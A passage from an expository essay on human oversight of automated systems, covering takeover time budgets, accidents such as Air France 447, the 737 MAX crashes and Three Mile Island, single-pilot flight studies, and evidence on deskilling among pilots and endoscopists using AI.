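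Defenders of the concept reply that researchers can measure it separately from the outcome. In 2008, a German team led by Dietrich Manzey worked out which readings participants needed to check before accepting a computer's diagnosis of a fault, and recorded which ones they checked. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked less than the others. In the laboratory, this meets Moray's demand for a standard, but accident investigators rarely have such complete records.

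The experiments give both sides some support. The students in the 1999 study did better overall with the aid, so it was reasonable to leave much of the monitoring to it. Following its wrong instructions is harder to excuse, because the students could have caught each error by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate. In the dermatology study, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated an answer thought that a source supported it, and 66% of the time when they did not. The physicians were therefore using a good clue, though it sometimes misled them.

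The *Royal Majesty*'s officers fell short even by Moray's standard. They were already plotting the ship's position every hour, and comparing it with Loran-C would have taken very little extra time. The need to check also grew as the ship approached one of the most dangerous stretches of the US coast. But they had no procedure requiring the comparison, and the equipment's designers had put the warning where the officers were unlikely to notice it. "Complacency" fairly describes how little they checked but doesn't explain why, and much of the responsibility lies with the cruise line and the designers.

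## Can a person take over in time?

An operator who notices that a machine has failed still has to work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out before the failure does harm. A simple budget compares these steps with the time available:

margin = time until harm − (time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a tank is overfilling and the plant will shut down ten minutes after the first alarm. The operator might need one minute to notice the alarm, three to find the stuck valve, one to decide to stop the pump and two to reach the switch. That leaves three minutes to spare. An operator who first blames a faulty gauge and spends four minutes checking it will be a minute too late.

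The deadline for a useful override is often earlier than the accident itself. A metro train travelling at 80 km/h would reach an obstacle 400 metres ahead in 18 seconds, but it needs about 250 metres to stop, so the driver has less than seven seconds to start braking. A wrong action may also leave operators with less time than if they had done nothing.

### How automation slows understanding

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied why people are slow to take over. Volunteers made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with varying amounts of help from a computer program. Some decided everything themselves, while others received recommendations, approved or vetoed the program's choices, or only watched it decide. Then the program failed and everyone had to decide alone.

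People who watched a fully automatic program took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked manually. They perceived the relevant information about as well but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively following the program's solution. If they are right, showing operators more data will not help much, because people in the experiment had already perceived the information they needed. Letting operators make part of the decision should help more, since people in the experiment who kept some control lost less of their understanding.

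Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it worsened performance when the automation failed and reduced people's awareness of the situation. These harms were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. For example, a cockpit display might predict where two aircraft will pass each other and leave the pilot to work out a response, or it might select the response itself by telling the pilot to climb.

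Researchers sometimes call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the bigger they are, the harder they fall. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that they did not find the trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator. They argued that findings from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex workplaces. Onnasch and her colleagues replied that the nuclear study was not a proper test of the effect.

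Professional crews have procedures, training and one another, which could protect them from a problem that affects a lone volunteer, but a designer can't assume that they will. The meta-analysis is a good reason to test takeovers whenever a machine starts choosing actions, though it doesn't reliably predict how badly a particular crew will do.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet while its captain rested outside the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, describes what followed.

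| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within seconds | One of the two co-pilots took the controls and began pulling the nose up |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The aircraft was climbing towards about 38,000 feet and losing speed |
| About 1 minute | The probes had cleared |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
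| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The co-pilot mostly kept pulling the nose up. According to the BEA, the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling.

The crew noticed the disconnection and acted on it almost at once, so they spent the time trying to understand the problem. At first the aircraft was flying normally and only its speed readings were wrong. If the crew had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly unchanged, they would have had a minute for the readings to return. Instead they climbed, which used up that minute and caused the aircraft to stall.

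The warning system made the stall harder to recognise. It treated measurements of the wings' angle as invalid when the indicated speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the stall.

The captain had far more experience than either co-pilot, but when he returned to the cockpit, his colleagues told him they had lost control and did not understand why. He had not seen the climb that caused the stall. The BEA also found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

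### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Pilots could override MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both 737 MAX crashes. Switches on the control column let them move the stabiliser back electrically. They could also turn off the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches and then adjust the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel.

MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it by using the electric switches, but if the faulty sensor still indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released them.

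Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it quickly, even without knowing that MCAS existed. In 2020, a US House of Representatives committee reported on an internal Boeing document that gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The document also recorded that taking more than ten seconds to react had proved "catastrophic" in a simulator.

A safety case that relies on a person taking over in time should be based on slow reaction times rather than the typical one. Suppose pilots have ten seconds to take over before they lose the aircraft, and that half react within four seconds but 5% take more than ten. One pilot in 20 would lose the aircraft, even though the typical pilot would have six seconds to spare.

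Boeing's tests were also easier than the real emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had moved the stabiliser in its simulator tests without reproducing the sensor fault that could set off MCAS, so the test pilots did not face the fault's other effects. In the accidents, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and heights while the crew was trying to work out why the nose kept dropping.

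On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times, according to the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee. The captain repeatedly countered the nose-down movements, but nobody on board knew what was causing them or that they would continue. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the previous evening. With an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, they used the cutout switches and reached their destination.

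Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report shows that the first officer called for the cutout switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the stabiliser was well out of position and the engines were still at take-off power. As the speed rose, the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel very hard to turn, and the first officer said it was not working.

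About two and a half minutes after the call for the cutout switches, the recorder shows the stabiliser moving electrically again, which suggests the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the recording ended within half a minute. US and French investigators later criticised the crew for not reducing engine power. Even so, the hand wheel was a poor last resort because it became unusable in the kind of dive it was supposed to prevent.

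Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, activate only once for each event and leave pilots able to counter it with the control column. These changes help more than asking pilots to react faster, because they give a slow or confused crew more time.

### The collision of the USS *John S. McCain*

Early on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was approaching the busy Singapore Strait. The commanding officer saw the helmsman struggling to manage both steering and speed, so he ordered another sailor to take over speed control at the neighbouring station. The sailors accidentally transferred steering as well, and the helmsman then reported that he had lost steering.

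The steering still worked, but control of it had moved to the other station. The transfer had also moved the rudder to its central position, and the ship began turning left towards the tanker *Alnic MC*. When the crew tried to slow down, they at first reduced power on only one of the two propeller shafts, which made the ship turn faster. Control passed between stations as sailors tried to recover it. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, killing ten sailors.

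At 20 knots, a ship covers a nautical mile in three minutes, and a nautical mile is little room in a crowded strait. The crew spent most of those three minutes responding to what they wrongly believed was a steering failure.

In its 2019 report, the NTSB blamed the Navy's weak oversight, which had led to poor training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also criticised the use of a backup steering mode in which one station could take control without the other's agreement. This mode let sailors take control quickly, but also made it easy to do so by accident. Some sailors on watch had come from a cruiser with different steering controls.

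The controls were on touchscreens. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that digital menus hid important information from the crew and that the accident shows the advantages of physical controls. The Navy decided in 2019 to put physical throttles back on its destroyers. A pair of levers would have made the mismatch between the two shafts easier to see and feel, but levers alone would not have shown the helmsman which station was steering. Every station needs to show who has control, and a transfer should require a clear handover.

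### One pilot awake and one asleep

Airlines carry three or four pilots on many long flights so that some can rest while two fly. Manufacturers have proposed carrying only two and letting one fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Regulators call this an extended minimum-crew operation. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing.

Manufacturers mainly argue that modern airliners need little attention in cruise. Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to review reduced crews, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, and Airbus worked with Cathay Pacific on a plan for long-haul flights. Supporters point out that cockpits in the 1950s had a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, whose work machines have since taken over. They also expect smaller crews to save money and relieve pilot shortages.

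European guidance already allows one pilot to take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit while the other flies. The new proposal would extend the solo period to between 120 and 150 minutes and add equipment to detect whether the flying pilot has fallen ill and keep the aircraft stable until the other returns.

EASA commissioned Dutch and German researchers to assess whether such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots in the cockpit throughout. In June 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that an equal level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The researchers' main concerns were how to detect an incapacitated pilot, how soon a sleeping pilot could help, and who would check the decisions of a pilot flying alone.

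The table applies the time budget to an emergency in which the pilot at the controls becomes incapacitated.

| Step | Both pilots in the cockpit | One pilot asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | About 90 seconds on average for a subtle case | Unknown for automatic monitoring; up to 15 minutes if cabin crew look in every 15 minutes |
| Understand | The other pilot has been following the flight | The other pilot must reconstruct up to two and a half hours of flight |
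| Decide | The other pilot is awake | Sleep may impair thinking for up to 35 minutes after waking |
| Act | The other pilot is at the controls | The other pilot may first have to reach the cockpit |

The 90-second figure comes from a 1971 simulation in which detection took between 30 seconds and four minutes. That is weak evidence for a modern standard, but the comparison with cabin crew is still useful. If cabin crew checked every 15 minutes, a pilot who fell ill at a random moment would go undiscovered for seven and a half minutes on average. A flight attendant might also miss confused behaviour that another pilot would recognise, and cargo flights may carry no cabin crew. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation.

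The 35-minute figure for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, comes from earlier studies. The project's own experiment did not reproduce it. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested five crews in an A320 simulator, starting at six in the morning. One pilot in each crew could sleep in the cockpit while wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity.

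For three crews, the destination airport closed 67 minutes into the solo segment, so the pilot flying had to wake the other. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the solo segment, which lasted two and a half hours, and faced the same engine fire 40 minutes after the segment ended. The resting pilots in these two crews slept an average of 99 minutes.

Both groups dealt with the fire equally quickly. But one of the three pilots who woke early judged himself unfit to act, so his colleague completed the actions alone and reported that this took more effort. The researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions but had trouble recruiting them. With three crews in one group and two in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a large effect. For example, if a third of newly woken pilots were dangerously slow, a group of three would include no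 slow pilots about 30% of the time.

The pilot who stays awake may also become drowsy. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. This resembles the decline in vigilance described earlier, made worse by boredom and having nobody to talk to. However, the pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower, which supports the manufacturers' claim that one person can handle a normal cruise.

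In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested how one pilot copes alone when a problem arises during cruise in an A350. In one flight a passenger's illness worsened, and in a second flight two hydraulic systems failed. The pilot flying had to decide when to call the other pilot back. In the medical emergency, pilots who called early had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport and corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed it together.

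The "resting" pilots in this experiment stayed awake in a briefing room or coffee bar, and a researcher brought them back to the cockpit about two minutes after the call. The rules then barred them from acting or helping to decide for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia. Most crews found this hard to follow, and several pilots called it unrealistic, particularly when the captain had to wait. In a real emergency, a pilot who has just woken would probably join in at once, whatever the procedure required.

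Some emergencies leave no time for recovery. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask within that time. The researchers assumed that the aircraft would begin an emergency descent by itself, but they could not say whether 15 seconds would be enough. Toilet breaks are a more ordinary difficulty, because healthy pilots need one a little more than every two hours on average and nobody else would be at the controls.

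Older accident data show that a second pilot can save lives when the other is incapacitated. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion study of flights with only one pilot on board, cites US records from 1980 to 1989. Pilots became incapacitated on 32 charter and similar flights, and 32 people died, all in single-pilot operations. On scheduled airline flights there were 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely in every one. The comparison exaggerates the danger of the new proposal, because the charter aircraft had no second pilot to wake and much less automation. The charter cases also came from accident records, which may leave out flights that ended safely.

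Milder impairment seems to be common. In a survey by the same project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would occur in about one in 200 solo segments of two and a half hours. But the survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness.

Zon and Roelen could not estimate how well the new systems would detect an ill pilot or help a waking one catch up, because the manufacturers did not disclose the details. Their study did not conclude that these flights would be dangerous, and better equipment might fill some of the gaps. But a company that wants to remove a working safeguard should have to show that its replacement works, and it cannot do that without disclosing the details. The savings are also uncertain, because the researchers expected none unless regulators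 also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

EASA has since turned its attention to "smart cockpit" technology for flights with two pilots. Gilbert noted in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency had already signalled this change in its January 2025 safety plan. EASA will consider smaller crews only if the new systems prove beneficial in normal service.

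US regulators have also become stricter about some much smaller aircraft. On 28 September 2026, the FAA said it would end exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). Jets flown under the exemptions had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations certified for one pilot. Both groups flew with one pilot, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of adding a second. The FAA also found falsified records and improper training among those using the exemptions.

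EASA's plan to test new equipment on two-pilot flights first is sensible, because a colleague can step in when the equipment misses something. Airlines could learn a lot about false alarms and drowsy pilots this way. Sudden collapses are so rare that most of the evidence on them will still have to come from simulators. Those trials will need sleeping pilots, unexpected failures and many more than five crews.

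## Do operators lose the skills they need to take over?

An operator who notices a failure in time must still be able to do the machine's job. As Bainbridge warned, that ability can fade through disuse, a loss researchers call deskilling. Operators may also perform poorly without the machine because they trained with it from the start and never learned to work without it, or because they are used to its help and try less hard, even though they still have the skill.

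The right remedy depends on the cause. Refresher training can restore a lost skill, but someone who never learned it needs the full course. If people have been making less effort, that effort may return by itself once the machine is permanently removed. To distinguish these causes, researchers would have to test people without the machine before they start using it, while they use it regularly, and after it is removed. None of the main studies does all three.

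### Hand-flying and mental work in the cockpit

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a flight management computer. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned height.

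Pilots' hand-flying skills remained fairly good. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 19% of cases when flying by hand and 8% with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 14 of 64 speed targets. Yet only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls, switched off.

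Pilots did worse at the mental tasks they had to do without the flight management computer: reading the chart, working out their position from radio beacons and deciding what came next.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height for the approach | 3 of 16 |
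| Identify the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. Most still knew how to work the equipment but lost track of the flight. Four read a new altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

The researchers also created three instrument faults and disabled the warnings for them. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many could not work out what. When the pilot's own altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude. Seven of those 12 had checked the other altimeters. When all the airspeed readings failed, as they did on Air France 447, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning sounded. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

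These results show what the pilots found hard, but they don't prove that automation was the cause. Casner and colleagues did not know how well the same pilots had navigated years earlier, and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft. Navigating by radio beacon may also be harder than hand-flying for any pilot. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did measure earlier skill in a 1971 experiment. They trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of what to do next.

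Airline pilots are supposed to check the computer's navigation as it works, so they are not idle in this way. However, the pilots Casner studied reported thinking about something other than the flight about 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5% when it was off. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). The researchers suggest that whether pilots keep their skills depends on whether they follow the computer's work. This is plausible, but the inattentive pilots may always have been worse navigators.

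### Colonoscopy in Poland and Japan

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for skill loss because clinics already count what doctors find. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates have a lower risk of bowel cancer later. AI systems help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

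Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the endoscopists still did many examinations without it. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in unaided examinations over the following three months. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

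Comparing the same doctors before and after rules out differences between doctors, but anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were under 60, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

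The workload also rose, from 795 examinations in the study to 1,382, after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and made room for other patients. Endoscopists who hurry find fewer adenomas, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also questions whether the date decided which of the later patients were examined without AI.

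The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the later period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations, also below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain that difference. If the AI had made up for a loss of unaided skill, this rate should have been at least as high as before. Either the AI helped little, or something such as a change in patients or workload lowered the rates both with and without AI.

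By contrast, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found that unaided detection did not decline from 2021 to 2023 at one Japanese centre, which installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, detection improved among endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed, and did not change significantly among the others.

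A slow loss of skill could appear over three years, but endoscopists could also gain enough experience in that time to hide it. Of 18,962 patients, the researchers excluded 13,245, including emergency cases and anyone examined by a novice. They then matched patients examined with and without AI, which left 4,712. The result therefore applies to established endoscopists examining fairly routine patients.

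### The letters and a Norwegian trial

Other doctors wrote letters in response to both studies. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling". An endoscopist who can rely on AI to point out growths may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. In their view, this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure whether the endoscopists had improved at anything else. Its researchers replied that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials must determine whether the effect is real.

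In a letter on the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that endoscopists had found more advanced growths and cancers without AI, and suggested that AI distracts them with trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 79 high-grade adenomas found without AI and 72 with it, and 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. With groups of equal size, the difference in adenomas is minor. Chance alone would split 47 cancers at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time, but the cancers averaged two centimetres across, so an endoscopist would be unlikely to miss them with or without AI. Okumura's explanation, that the two groups of patients differed in unrecorded ways, is therefore more likely.

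The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least five millimetres.

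| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced group, the result is consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The order of the phases was fixed, and the inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

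Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had given it up. An effect that disappears once endoscopists stop using AI altogether looks more like reduced effort than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. Expecting support can't be the whole explanation in Poland, where endoscopists could see that the AI was off, but they may have carried over a habit of searching less carefully from the days when they used it.

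The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study. A randomised trial of skill loss could assign some endoscopists to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) used a randomised design in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, but they studied how making the devices available affects detection rather than skill loss.

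### Doctors who learn with AI from the start

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided examinations each did after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI had kept trainees from learning to search for themselves. The AI-trained endoscopists also appeared to spend about a minute longer on each inspection, though the times were missing for 38% of patients. The researchers think that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look more carefully.

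The study had 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and they were not randomly assigned to their training. In earlier research, trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If trainees' rates have a standard deviation of six points, the average rates of two randomly chosen groups of three will differ by at least five points about 30% of the time, even with identical training. The result is still some evidence against the worst fears, at least for spotting growths on a screen. It offers little evidence about tasks such as diagnosis, where AI can do the reasoning as well as the visual search.

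### How much practice is enough?

Aviation rules reflect the finding that mental skills fade faster. According to Casner and colleagues, US pilots are allowed to fly alone in good weather after almost two years without flying, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months. US airline pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days, though this does not measure how much of each flight they flew by hand. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed and to recover from a full stall.

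Beyond this, regulators mostly give advice. In 2013, the FAA and EASA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, and many airlines do. But in 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to know how often pilots did so. The rules for US nuclear reactor operators are stricter. To keep a licence active, operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and they rehearse emergencies in a simulator as part of a training cycle that lasts up to two years.

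There is little evidence on how much practice operators need. In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann reported a test in which 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Casner, who counted only large errors, found that hand-flying skills survive, so hand-flying probably gets less precise long before it becomes dangerous. Four months without practice is evidently too long for procedures and navigation, but researchers have not established what interval would be short enough.

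The kind of practice matters too. Casner and colleagues think that flying by hand while following a flight director's cues is probably not enough to keep pilots good at reading their instruments. Seven of their 16 pilots had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in airline training, but these seven handled the simulated faults no better than the rest. This may be because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures, which pilots learn to recognise without getting better at diagnosis.

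Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors who perform colonoscopies regularly practice with the AI off, and that hospitals track their results with and without AI separately. Separate tracking is inexpensive and would reveal a decline. The case for practice without AI is less clear. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and if they did lose skill, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

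### Does it matter if the machine is always available?

Losing a skill can be worth what is gained. The Week's *‘Deskilling’* quotes an argument from The Atlantic that calculators weakened mental arithmetic but let more people do mathematics. That loss is acceptable because calculators rarely give wrong answers, a broken one is usually obvious, and the sum can wait until someone finds another. A clinic can likewise postpone a routine colonoscopy if its AI stops working, but a crew cannot pause a flight when its automation fails.

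Even where waiting is possible, the machine has to be good enough to make up for the lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raised the Polish endoscopists' original rate by that much, they would find adenomas in 36.5% of patients when using it. Even if their unaided rate fell to 22.4%, the centres would then find adenomas in more patients than before if they used AI in at least 43% of examinations. But the rate they actually recorded with AI was 25.3%, and at that rate they would find adenomas in fewer patients than before however often they used it. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in them may have done worse without AI after getting used to it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without examining how each trial was designed.

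A machine that is always available can still be wrong. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre (2025), one expert warned that a biased AI could make mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised". An endoscopist who can no longer spot a flat growth cannot notice when the AI fails to mark one. The argument that a lost skill doesn't matter if the machine is always available therefore holds only where nobody relies on the operator to catch the machine's errors. A hospital or airline that accepts the loss of a skill should also stop counting the operator as a backup for that task in its safety calculations.

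## When does human intervention make things worse?

Operators with the skill and time to take over can still be wrong to do so. The case for restricting overrides gets stronger as machines improve. Letting people overrule a machine reduces losses on average only if:

q × h × B > (1 − q) × f × C

Here *q* is the probability that the machine is wrong, *h* is the share of its errors that operators correct, and *B* is the loss each correction prevents. *f* is the share of the machine's correct actions that operators wrongly stop, and *C* is the loss each wrongful stop causes.

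Suppose a machine in a plant acts 10,000 times and is wrong ten times. Its operators correct nine of the ten errors but also stop 1% of the correct actions, which is about 100. If every mistake does equal harm, the plant would be much safer without an override. The operators would have to wrongly stop fewer than one correct action in 1,000 to keep the override from adding harm. If the machine became ten times more reliable, that limit would fall to about one in 10,000.

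### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

Two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, low pressure automatically started emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operators switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, explained in 1979 why the operators thought this was right.

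- The water level was high and rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the cooling system's pressure. Their training had taught them never to let it fill completely, because they could then lose control of the pressure.
- No instrument measured the water level in the reactor core, so they relied on the pressuriser. This is normally a good guide, but steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank while the core lost it.
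- The relief valve's indicator light had gone out. They took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the control system had sent the signal to close.
- The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which should have suggested a leak. But the valve had already been leaking slightly for weeks, so they expected a high temperature.

The falling pressure was evidence that the system was losing coolant, but alarms were sounding all over the control room. According to Goedicke and colleagues, a single-line printer also reported the plant's status too slowly to be useful. Nobody closed a backup valve to stop the leak until more than two hours after the accident began. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

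The commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. That makes it one of the clearest cases of a harmful override. But 18 months earlier, operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had also cut back emergency cooling when a relief valve stuck open. Their reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

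Two crews made the same mistake for much the same reason, so replacing the individuals would probably not have prevented it. After the accident, US regulators told operators of similar plants to keep emergency cooling running until the coolant was well below its boiling point. Operators could still override the system, but no longer based on the pressuriser level alone.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working at two stations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning on his radar screen. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so controllers at another centre who saw the danger could not reach him.

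The table follows the 2004 report by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS, the collision avoidance system, alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | The controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft descend |
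| 29 seconds | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS instructions, but the controller does not take this in |
| 8 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 seconds | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when they received a TCAS instruction to climb. One pilot pointed out the contradiction, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They had good reason to trust him. A controller normally sees all the traffic in the area, this one had given his order twice, and the aircraft's manual described controllers' instructions as a more important protection than TCAS. International rules were unclear about what to do when a controller's instructions conflicted with TCAS.

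The controller did not know that TCAS had instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, while the two TCAS units were tracking each other continuously and had coordinated instructions in opposite directions. TCAS therefore had better information about this encounter, but the crew had no way to know that, or to know that disobeying it would undo the coordination the other crew relied on.

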